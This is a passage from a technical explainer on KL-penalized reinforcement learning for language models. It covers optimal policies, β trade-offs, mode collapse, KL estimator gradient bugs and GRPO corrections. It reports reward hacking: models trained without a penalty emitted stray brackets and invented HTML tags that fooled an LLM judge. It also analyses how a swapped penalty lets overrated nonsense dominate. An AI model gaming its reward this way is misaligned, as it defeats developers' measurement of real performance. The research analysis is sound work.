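The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so the optimum is unique. Fan (2026) derives the same formula in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to 1.

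Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and β is 0.5. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives the better response. With the penalty, the two responses have weights of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 and 0.9, so the optimal policy gives the better one with probability 0.74/1.64 ≈ 0.45. Always giving the better response would score 1 − 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ −0.15 on the penalized objective, which is less than the reference model's score of 0.1.

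The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the better response, in percent, for other values of β and other reference probabilities.

| β | Reference 50% | Reference 10% | Reference 1% | Reference 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 23 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 45 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 86 | 36 | 5 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 99.6 | 96 |

The reward multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(1/β), whatever those odds were under the reference model. A response that the reference model rarely gives therefore needs a weaker penalty to become common. The model gives the better response at least half the time only if β is below 0.46 when the reference probability is 10 percent, and below 0.14 when it is 0.1 percent.

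The optimal policy under the KL penalty still earns the most reward possible within a limit on KL divergence from the reference model, and β acts as the Lagrange multiplier for that limit. At β = 0.5, the limit is 0.41, which is the optimal policy's own KL divergence from the reference model.

### Entropy bonuses

If the reference model gives all K responses the same probability, KL(π‖π_ref) equals ln K minus the entropy of π, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Penalizing this divergence therefore amounts to adding an entropy bonus, a common way to keep an agent exploring. The bonus also moves the optimum. With β = 0.5 and two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy gives the better response 88 percent probability instead of 100.

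*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the general KL penalty into an entropy bonus and a term that rewards responses with a high reference probability. The second term is necessary for language models because most possible strings of text are nonsense. If one good response has reward 1 and a thousand nonsense strings have reward 0, then using only an entropy bonus over whole responses, with weight β = 0.5, would give the good response less than 1 percent of the probability at the optimum.

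### Why developers accept a shifted optimum

The reward model scores some responses wrongly, so the policy that maximizes its score is often undesirable. Suppose the two-response example also includes a nonsense string that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1.5 and that the reference model produces one time in a million.

| β | Better response (%) | Nonsense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.001 |
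| 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 82 | 18 |
| 0.04 | 27 | 73 |
| No penalty | 0 | 100 |

Weakening the penalty improves the model at first, but weakening it too much ruins the model. The developer doesn't know which errors the reward model makes or how rare they are under the reference model, so finding a good β takes trial and error.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show both sides of this trade-off in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths, using either a rule that checks the answer or another small language model as the judge. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

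| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No KL penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |

With the rule-based reward, the penalty had little or no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. With the judge, the larger model almost stopped solving problems without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that training without it produced superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge. They did not tune β for these tasks, so a better value might have done less harm. They note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

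Staying close to the reference model can also protect older skills. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. Fitting the model only to examples of the new behaviour drives the old one's share to zero, even if the model could represent both perfectly. Minimising KL(π‖p) preserves the old behaviour when the target p includes it.

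### Bias inherited from the reference model

The formula limits the probability of responses the reference model rarely gives, whether they are good or nonsense. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan point out that a target of this form can only preserve or reweight what a frozen reference model already does. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

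*Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a political example. A reference model answers a question with a left-leaning response 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the neutral response only 23 percent of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the developer uses rewards of 3 and 0 instead, the neutral share rises to 69 percent and the user's average value to 1.69.

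They treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer chooses a reward between 0 and a bound B for each response, knowing that training will produce the corresponding π*. Raising the reward of one response takes probability from all the others, which benefits the user only if that response is worth more than the current average. The best reward is therefore B for responses worth more than the resulting policy's average value and 0 for those worth less. In the political example, B is 3 and this threshold is 1.69.

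With only two responses, stretching the reward gap from 1 to 3 is equivalent to dividing β by three. Wang and colleagues keep β at 1 because stronger pressure tends to produce degenerate text, but stretching the reward also applies that pressure. They acknowledge the risk and show that B/β limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, up to a constant. With many responses, the threshold rule does more than lower β, because it gives the same reward to every response above the threshold. It no longer distinguishes good responses from excellent ones, and a bad response that the reward model scores just above the threshold gets the full bonus.

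In practice, they replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one. They tested this version on methods that steer a model as it writes, without retraining. On average across the test settings, GPT-4 judged the results at least as good as each competing method's more than 66 percent of the time.

### When the optimum has little variety

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning, a change researchers call mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the optimum itself has little variety, so even perfect training would lose it. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and gives

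ln(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

When two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a small difference in reward makes their probabilities under the optimal policy enormously different. With β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If 60 percent of people prefer one of two responses, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then gives the majority's choice 98 percent of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty that makes the policy match people's preferences. With two equally likely responses, an entropy bonus of weight 1 would also reproduce the 60 percent exactly.

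When two responses have the same reward, the last term vanishes and β has no effect on their ratio. Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. The optimal policy produces the first nine times as often as the second. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers rarer but does not change that ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose cancelling this bias by adding reward to good but rare responses. The bonus is β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the most common good response is, so the rarer solution in this example would get 0.5 × ln 9 ≈ 1.1 at β = 0.5. Every response above a chosen quality threshold then has the same probability at the optimum.

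They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. With the ordinary objective, all but one run converged to a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the reference model. With the bonus, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often. In a creative writing task with Qwen3-1.7B, the bonus raised the score from a reward model not used in training from 1.28 to 1.45, but most of the differences in variety were within the margin of error. In two drug-design tasks, training with the bonus produced roughly 4 to 12 percent more distinct high-scoring molecules.

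The number experiment supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. The two answers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy should keep the reference model's ratio between them. Unless that ratio was already extreme, runs that produced only one answer were more concentrated than the optimal policy, and any run that settled on 2 ended on the answer that policy makes less likely.

### Other explanations for lost variety

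Using KL(π_ref‖π) as the penalty changes the optimum, raising the probability of the better response in the two-response example from 45 to 59 percent, but equally rewarded responses still keep their reference ratio. An older explanation attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. On this view, minimising KL(π‖p) makes π settle on one peak of a target p, while minimising KL(p‖π) makes it cover all of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss to the first direction. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that the directions behave this way mainly when π is too simple to match p, as when fitting a single bell curve to two peaks. Language models are far more flexible than a single bell curve.

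*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does. But users will never see a response that is 10⁴³ times less likely than another, so this guarantee has little practical value when β is small.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to the reward objective and the way gradient training optimizes it. Softmax updates scale with a response's current probability, so the more probable of two equally good responses gets the larger update, which widens the gap between them.

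In the maths problem with two correct solutions, suppose training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient of the reward in very small steps, with no KL penalty. By the time 99 percent of answers are correct, the ratio between the two solutions has grown from 9:1 to about 240:1, even though any mixture of the two scores the same. A penalty with β = 0.001 would barely change the path up to that point, but in the long run it would bring the ratio back to 9:1.

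Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty gives the objective a unique optimum in which every response keeps some probability, so Sinha and colleagues overstate their case in calling collapse inevitable even with one of these terms. Between equally good answers, the growth of the leader's advantage also slows as wrong answers disappear, whereas they describe it as exponential. Their main point still holds, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also studies collapse with β set to zero, so a reference model cannot be the cause there.

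To fix this, they divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group, which makes the ideal probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a simulated grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the corrected version found all four. Proportional probabilities would be a poor target for some safety problems. In the three-response example, with helpfulness as the reward, the model would give the full answer 56 percent of the time and refuse 6 percent.

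*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to separate the two causes by measuring how often two sampled answers agree. In the maths example, two answers agree 50 percent of the time if the model splits evenly between the correct solutions, 82 percent under the optimal policy for a small β, and 97 percent after the training just described. The objective accounts for 32 points of the increase and the training process for the other 15. Those shares depend on the reference model and the reward, and the paper does not measure them for real systems.

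Some failures can't come from the objective. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report long runs in which accuracy suddenly dropped, including runs with a KL penalty. An optimum concentrated on one correct method would still be accurate. They also prove that a KL-penalised optimum can concentrate almost entirely on one strategy when the reward gap is large relative to β. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to random errors that accumulate over long runs and gradually degrade the target.

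Changing the target can also spread improvement more evenly across prompts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, consider rewarding a model if at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that the optimum keeps its usual form, but with β replaced on each prompt by β/(k(1 − p)^(k−1)), where p is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. With β = 0.5 and k = 4, the success rate on a problem that the reference model solves 1 percent of the time rises to 24 percent, compared with 7 percent under the ordinary objective. On a problem that it solves 90 percent of the time, the rate stays at about 90 percent, compared with 98.5, because the new objective gives less incentive to improve on problems the model can already solve. The relative probabilities of two correct solutions to the same problem are still the same as in the reference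 model.

### Resetting the reference model

A developer who finds the reference model too restrictive can replace it with the current policy during training. If each round of training reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β), so k rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(kr/β) and reach the same optimum as a single run with β divided by k. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the better response rises from 10 to 45 percent in the first round and to 86 percent in the second, the same as in one run with β = 0.25.

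Ackermann and colleagues compared the two approaches on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model served as the true reward, and training used a smaller reward model fitted to its outputs. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the large model scored above a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
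| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, resetting the reference model each round with β = 0.3 should have the same optimum after five rounds as keeping it fixed with β = 0.06. At that point, the smaller reward model scored the two policies about equally, but the true reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β matched the resets. Dividing β by the current round number, without changing the reference model, did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets.

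The same theoretical target led to different trained models. Ackermann and colleagues think resets steer training towards flat regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate. Within each round, the gradient and the reward model's errors shrank together. There may also be a simpler reason for the difference, which is that the two targets are equal only if every round reaches its optimum. If a round stops early, the next one starts from a different reference model than the theory assumes, which changes the final target.

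Resets also helped less consistently on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They raised the win rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 16.9 to 17.4 percent but lowered that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 52.8 to 49.2 percent.

Ackermann and colleagues then dropped the KL penalty and penalised the squared size of the gradient directly. The gradient is zero at an exact optimum, so the penalty is zero there too, and the best policy for the reward model remains the best. The penalty can still affect which solution training reaches. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate to 59.2 percent. In the maths experiment with a judge, the larger model reached 67.8 percent accuracy with the gradient penalty, compared with 55.5 percent with a KL penalty.

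Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. They also warn that the method could favour regions that are flat but wrong. Near-constant refusal in the three-response example is such a region. A gradient penalty would not move a model away from it and could help keep the model there.

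## When the code follows the gradient of a different penalty

The closed-form optimum for a KL penalty assumes that training follows the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), but much language-model training code follows the gradient of a different penalty. Although the penalty estimate the developer sees is correct on average, the updates lead to a different policy. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, where the reference model gives the better response 10 percent of the time, optimizing the stated objective raises that share to 45 percent, while a popular implementation raises it to 59 percent.

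### A correct average with the wrong gradient

Training code estimates the KL divergence, because no program can sum it over every possible string of text. The code samples responses from the current policy, computes a number k(y) for each response y and takes the average. The estimator is unbiased if the expected value of k(y) equals the KL divergence.

An unbiased estimate of a penalty can have a biased gradient. Suppose a model refuses with probability p, and a program records 1 for each refusal and 0 for each answer. The expected value of a record is p, so its gradient with respect to p is 1. But each record is a constant, so its derivative is 0. The average rises with p because refusals become more common, and differentiating each record separately leaves out this change.

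For a KL estimator, changing the parameters changes both how often each response appears and the number k(y) attached to it. The product rule gives

∇ Σ π(y)k(y) = Σ π(y)∇k(y) + Σ k(y)∇π(y).

Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇ln π(y), the second sum is the expected value of k(y)∇ln π(y), which a program can also estimate from samples. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients in machine learning, treats the sampled responses as fixed data, so if a developer puts k(y) in the loss and differentiates it, the software computes only the first sum.

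A developer can instead subtract βk(y) from the reward. The program then treats k(y) as a fixed number, and the reinforcement learning update multiplies it by ∇ln π(y), which computes only the second sum.

### Three estimators and two places to put them

Most code uses one of three KL estimators that John Schulman described in a blog post. Each depends on the ratio u = π_ref(y)/π(y). Suppose training has raised the probability of the better response from 10 to 50 percent. Then u is 0.2 for the better response and 1.8 for the worse one, and the true KL divergence is 0.51.

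| Estimator | Formula | Better response | Worse response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −ln u | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| K2 | ½(ln u)² | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| K3 | u − 1 − ln u | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

K1 and K3 are unbiased, and K2 is not. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than K1, so many developers prefer it.

The ranking changes when we compare gradients. The next table shows how fast each version of the penalty appears to rise as the probability of the better response increases. The correct rate at this point is ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

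| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| K2 | 1.12 | 2.20 | 3.32 |
| K3 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 2.20 |

K1 is correct when used in the reward, but in the loss it only adds noise to training and does not hold the model near the reference model, whatever β is. Differentiating it there gives +2 for each better response and −2 for each worse one, and these cancel on average. The same happens for any policy, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their total has zero gradient.

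When used in the loss, K2 has the wrong value but the right gradient. Differentiating half the square of ln(π/π_ref) gives ln(π/π_ref)∇ln π, which is what K1 contributes when used in the reward.

K3 in the loss has a gradient, but it belongs to another penalty. The −ln u part of K3 is K1, which contributes nothing on average. The u part contributes

−Σ π(y) (π_ref(y)/π(y)) ∇ln π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y)∇ln π(y),

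and this is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies swapped. *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, put K3 in the loss, and many later programs copied it.

Putting K3 in the reward is worse, because its expected gradient is that of KL(π‖π_ref) minus that of KL(π_ref‖π). Near the reference model the two almost cancel, so the penalty has little effect. Further away, the subtracted part can dominate and push the policy away from the reference model. When the better response in the example has a probability of 50 percent, the penalty still pushes in the right direction, but with little more than a quarter of the correct strength. At 90 percent, the K3 penalty is 5.80 for the worse response and only 1.31 for the better one. The worse response is now much rarer than under the reference model, so the penalty should make it more likely, as K1 does with a value of −2.20, but K3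 in the reward makes it even rarer.

These problems arise because the samples come from the policy being trained. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) warns against differentiating K1 in that case, but shows that differentiating either K1 or K3 gives the correct gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) when the samples come from the reference model. The reference model doesn't change during training, so the gradient term that automatic differentiation drops is zero.

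### The optimum of the swapped penalty

For a single choice among responses, K3 in the loss makes training maximise the average reward minus β KL(π_ref‖π). To find the optimum, add a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 and set the derivative for each response to zero. This gives r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, so

π(y) = βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-response example, λ is about 1.085, and the better response gets 0.05/0.085 ≈ 0.59.

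The difference between the two optima depends on β. The table gives the percentage of better responses, again with a reference probability of 10 percent.

| β | KL(π‖π_ref), the stated penalty | KL(π_ref‖π), the swapped penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.25 | 86 | 78 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9 | 91 |

The swapped penalty is looser than the stated one when β is large and tighter when β is small. As β falls, the odds of the worse response shrink exponentially under the stated penalty, but its probability shrinks only about in proportion to β under the swapped one. At β = 0.1, the worse response still appears 9 percent of the time, roughly two hundred times as often as under the stated objective. If that response is the harmful one, a developer who reads only the paper's formula would have no reason to expect it so often.

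The strength of the swapped penalty also depends on an arbitrary choice in how Schulman reduced the noise. K3 equals K1 plus u − 1, a correction whose average is zero. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that multiplying this correction by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased. But in the loss, that constant multiplies the whole penalty. Doubling it in our example has the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the better response from 59 to 32 percent, although the reported KL stays correct on average.

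### Responses made of many tokens

Each token in a language model's response affects how the model chooses later tokens. The KL divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Most code estimates the penalty token by token and differentiates each estimate separately, so the gradient omits the effect of early tokens on later penalties.

Suppose a response can begin with A or B, and the reference model and the trained model both begin with each half the time. After A, the trained model continues exactly as the reference model would. After B, its continuation has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference model. If we hold the continuations fixed and both get the same reward, the best policy under the full penalty begins with B only 27 percent of the time, because B leads to a later penalty of β. For the first token, a token-by-token loss compares only that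 token's probabilities, which already match the reference model's, so it leaves B at 50 percent. This happens even with K2, whose gradient is right for each token taken alone.

The correct update weights each token by the sum of ln(π/π_ref) over that token and all later ones. The sum excludes earlier tokens because a token cannot affect what the model has already written. Putting K1 for the whole response in the reward gives the correct gradient.

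K3 in the loss is harder to characterise for sequences than for a single choice. At each token it follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), but the text before that token is sampled from π, whereas a true KL(π_ref‖π) over whole responses would use text sampled from π_ref. Tang and Munos note that the resulting gradient is not part of the gradient of any known sequence-level divergence. The formula βπ_ref/(λ − r) therefore describes a single choice and is only suggestive for long responses.

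Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) add in *A Comedy of Estimators* that such an update may not be the gradient of any objective. If it isn't, there is no score that training reliably improves, and the usual reasons to expect training to settle near an optimum no longer apply.

### Runs that reach the other optimum

Tang and Munos first tested the theory on a problem whose answer they could compute exactly. A policy chose among 100 responses with random rewards, and each update used four samples. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

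When training aimed only to reduce KL(π‖π_ref), putting K1 in the loss increased it, presumably because the noise moved the parameters at random. Putting K3 in the loss reduced this KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. Both directions of KL are zero when the policies match, so a developer who ran only this test might conclude that K3 worked.

The difference appeared once a reward was added. With the correct gradient, training ended closer to the stated optimum when each update used more samples. With K3 in the loss, more samples eventually stopped bringing training closer to that optimum but kept bringing it closer to the wrong policy, βπ_ref/(λ − r).

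Their language-model results are less dramatic. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and plotted reward against distance from the reference model. For a given reward, the model moved furthest with K1 in the loss, as expected without a working penalty. K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves. Tang and Munos think this is because the models stayed close to the reference model, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. For example, if the probability of the better response rises from 10 to 12 percent, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.0021 and KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.0020. If it rises to 99 percent, they are 2.2 and 3.8.

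To test a case where the policies start far apart, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising KL(π‖π_ref), with the larger model as the reference. Training with K3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient did better, and gradients that accounted for later tokens did better still. The versions with extra noise reduction learned fastest.

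### Four configurations on the same maths problems

Shah and colleagues compared K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. They sampled five responses to each problem and compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other four, without dividing by the spread.

| Configuration | Expected gradient | What happened |
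|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

Training with K1 in the loss was unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen in some runs. Stable runs gave results similar to training with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages zero. The collapses with K3 in the reward also fit the theory, since this setup can push a policy away from the reference model.

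Using K3 in the loss is the troublesome case, because a developer could watch every standard graph and see nothing wrong. The accuracy curves look healthy, and the logged KL doesn't reveal the problem either. It is the average of K3, which correctly estimates KL(π‖π_ref) on fresh samples even while the updates follow the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).

The substitution coincided with lower scores. The next table shows the average relative improvement of models trained with K1 in the reward over those trained with K3 in the loss, at β = 0.05. The in-domain tests were two sets of maths problems, and the out-of-domain tests were college physics, chemistry and biology.

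| Model | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

K1 in the reward performed better on both models, but Qwen gained more outside maths and Llama gained more within it. These results give little support to a general claim that the correct gradient mainly helps on unfamiliar tasks.

Some of the gap may also come from the choice of β rather than from correctness, because the same β has a different effect under each penalty. In the two-response example with β = 0.05, the stated optimum gives the better response almost always, while the swapped one gives it 96 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues found that larger weights hurt performance in both configurations, and 0.05 was the smallest non-zero weight in this comparison. K3 in the loss might have closed some of the gap with a smaller β. Tang and Munos avoided this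 problem by comparing the two at equal distances from the reference model, and they saw little difference.

Stronger evidence comes from a further test by Shah and colleagues, who put K3 in both the reward and the loss. This restores the correct gradient because each position supplies the part that the other lacks (0.60 and 1.60 in our example). Trained on Qwen with β = 0.1, this version beat K3 in the loss alone and did best on the science questions, while K1 in the reward did best on maths. K3 had collapsed in one position and underperformed in the other, but it worked well once the code included both parts of its gradient. However, the comparison still held β fixed across two different penalties.

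The experiments also covered asynchronous training, where the samples come from an older copy of the policy to keep the hardware from sitting idle. None of the four configurations has the correct gradient in this setting. Even so, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty, and K1 in the reward again gave the better final model.

### Corrections, and a new problem with GRPO

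The simplest correction is to move K1 to the reward. Shah and colleagues list the settings for three popular libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and report that a fourth, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL loss. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) studies how to train a small model to imitate a large one, and it also deliberately uses K1 as a reward.

This correction can fail in GRPO. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, put the KL penalty in the reward on three Qwen3 models, and all three collapsed. When every response in a group is right, the rewards differ only by their KL penalties. If β is 0.001, those differences are a few thousandths, but GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which scales them up to the size of the usual gap between right and wrong answers, whatever β is. Shah and colleagues avoided this because their training methods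 left out the division.

Yao and colleagues describe the problem more generally. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO's division makes training follow the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. Subtracting the KL penalty before the division changes that objective differently for each group. Their remedy, FRPO, normalises the original rewards first and then subtracts β times the sum of ln(π/π_ref) over the current and later tokens. Including later tokens in the sum also restores the effect of early tokens on later penalties.

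The table gives the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over the paper's six maths benchmarks.

| Model | No KL penalty | K3 in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO was clearly ahead on the largest model, but K3 in the loss did better on the middle one, with a lead of almost nine points on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. A correct gradient makes training optimize the stated objective, but that objective may not give the best benchmark score.

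Putting K2 in the loss is another option when a program treats a whole response as one choice. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, adopted it for models that refine all the words of a response together instead of writing from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, training fluctuated and then collapsed with K1, stagnated at a low reward with K3, and improved steadily with K2. K3 probably failed partly because its gradient is wrong and partly because its ratio u can become enormous over a whole response, which makes the updates erratic.

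DeepSeek's V3.2 technical report keeps K3 in the loss but corrects its gradient by multiplying K3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the frozen copy of the policy that generated the samples. Before the first update this ratio equals 1, so it doesn't change the value of K3. But the ratio still has a gradient, so differentiating the product gives K3∇ln π + ∇K3, which is both parts of the formula. The ratio also corrects for samples from an older policy. When it is applied one token at a time, however, it recovers only the penalty at that token and, as Yao and colleagues point out, still leaves out the penalties at later tokens.

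Adoption of DeepSeek's correction has been uneven. As of version 1.6.0 of TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, the *GRPO Trainer* documentation described K3 in the loss, with the correction available but switched off by default. By version 1.10.0, Hugging Face's *Paper Index* listed the correction as on by default. The earlier page also set β to zero by default, citing studies that found the KL penalty unnecessary for GRPO, so many users would have had no penalty to correct. Research papers still use the old form. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) derives GRPO's gradient by differentiating a per-token estimator it calls "unbiased", which is true of the estimator's value but not its gradient.

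### Whether the substitute is good enough

Tang and Munos call the swapped direction a bug because the developers who wrote down KL(π‖π_ref) did not choose KL(π_ref‖π). The swapped penalty could still be defended as reasonable. It is zero only at the reference model, K3 in the loss trains stably, and in Yao and colleagues' tests K3 in the loss sometimes beat the corrected version. Tang and Munos also cite concurrent work that treats the swapped direction as one of several design options.

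If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum under the swapped penalty keeps every response at no less than β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, which is one eleventh at β = 0.1. Some developers would want this because it could protect useful old behaviour that the new reward ignores. But it protects harmful behaviour equally well, which is why the worse response in the example never fell below 9 percent at β = 0.1.

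A developer who added the KL penalty to guard against reward hacking gets much less protection from the swapped version, KL(π_ref‖π), than from the stated one. With β = 0.5, the one-in-a-million nonsense string that the reward model overrates makes up 0.001 percent of responses at the stated optimum and 60 percent at the swapped one. KL(π_ref‖π) averages over what the reference model would write, so a string that the reference model almost never writes adds almost nothing to the average, however often the trained model writes it. Training might never find such a string, though, because it would first have to appear in a sample.

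This weakness matters less for maths problems with a reliable answer checker. It also matters less at the very small weights common in that work, since at β = 0.001 neither penalty would keep the nonsense string out of the optimum. The substitution is most dangerous when the reward comes from a learned model and β is large enough for the stated penalty to have a substantial effect, as in training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

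Even a developer who is happy with the swapped penalty needs to know which penalty the code applies, because a value of β tuned for one is wrong for the other. If a developer settled on K3 in the loss with β = 0.1 and then upgraded to a library with the correction switched on, the same configuration file would produce a different optimum. In the two-response example, the share of worse responses would fall from 9 percent to 0.04 percent. With the nonsense string included, that string's share would fall from 92 percent to 0.15 percent.

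## Safety losses in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce example responses instead of maximising a reward. A developer fine-tuning a model for a task can add a safety loss, for example by mixing in examples of refusals. The weight on an added term usually affects which model training should converge to, as it does for a KL penalty, but it has no such effect when the same model minimises both losses.

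### When one model minimises both losses

Let T be the task loss, S the safety loss and w a positive weight. Suppose a single model reaches the lowest possible values of both losses, T* and S*. Every model's total loss, T + wS, is then at least T* + wS*, and equals that value only if the model reaches both minima. So for any positive weight, the models that minimise the total are exactly those that minimise both losses.

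A model with two parameters, x and y, might have a task loss of (x + y − 2)², which is lowest at every point on the line x + y = 2. A safety loss of y² is lowest wherever y is 0. Only the point (2, 0) minimises both losses, so it also minimises their weighted sum, whatever positive weight the safety loss has. Adding the safety loss only narrows the choice among models that are equally good at the task.

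With a task loss of (x − 1)² and a safety loss of x², no value of x minimises both. If the safety loss is multiplied by a weight w and added to the task loss, the total is lowest at x = 1/(1 + w), which is 0.5 when w = 1 and 0.1 when w = 9.

Even when a shared minimum exists, the weight affects how fast training reaches it. Suppose gradient descent on the first pair of losses starts at (1, 1), which is already optimal for the task, and uses a step size of 0.1. With w = 1, y falls below 0.001 within 100 steps. With w = 0.01, y is still about 0.37 after 1,000 steps. A developer who stopped there might mistake unfinished training for a compromise produced by the small weight.

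Measuring the two gradients separately at the end of a run can distinguish these cases. At a shared minimum, both are zero. At a compromise such as x = 0.5, neither is zero, but they cancel once weighted. In an unfinished run, they don't cancel. The gradients must be computed over the whole dataset, because small batches are noisy. Even then, the measurement doesn't distinguish an optimum from a bad stationary point.

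### Training examples that overlap

Language models usually learn from examples by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each example response. For each prompt, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the weighted frequencies of responses in the data.

Suppose a prompt appears with 900 task answers and 100 refusals, and each refusal has a weight of 3. If the model refuses with probability p, the loss is −900 ln(1 − p) − 300 ln p. The loss is lowest at p = 300/1,200, so a model that minimizes it refuses 25 percent of the time. The rate would be 10 percent at a weight of 1 and 50 percent at a weight of 9.

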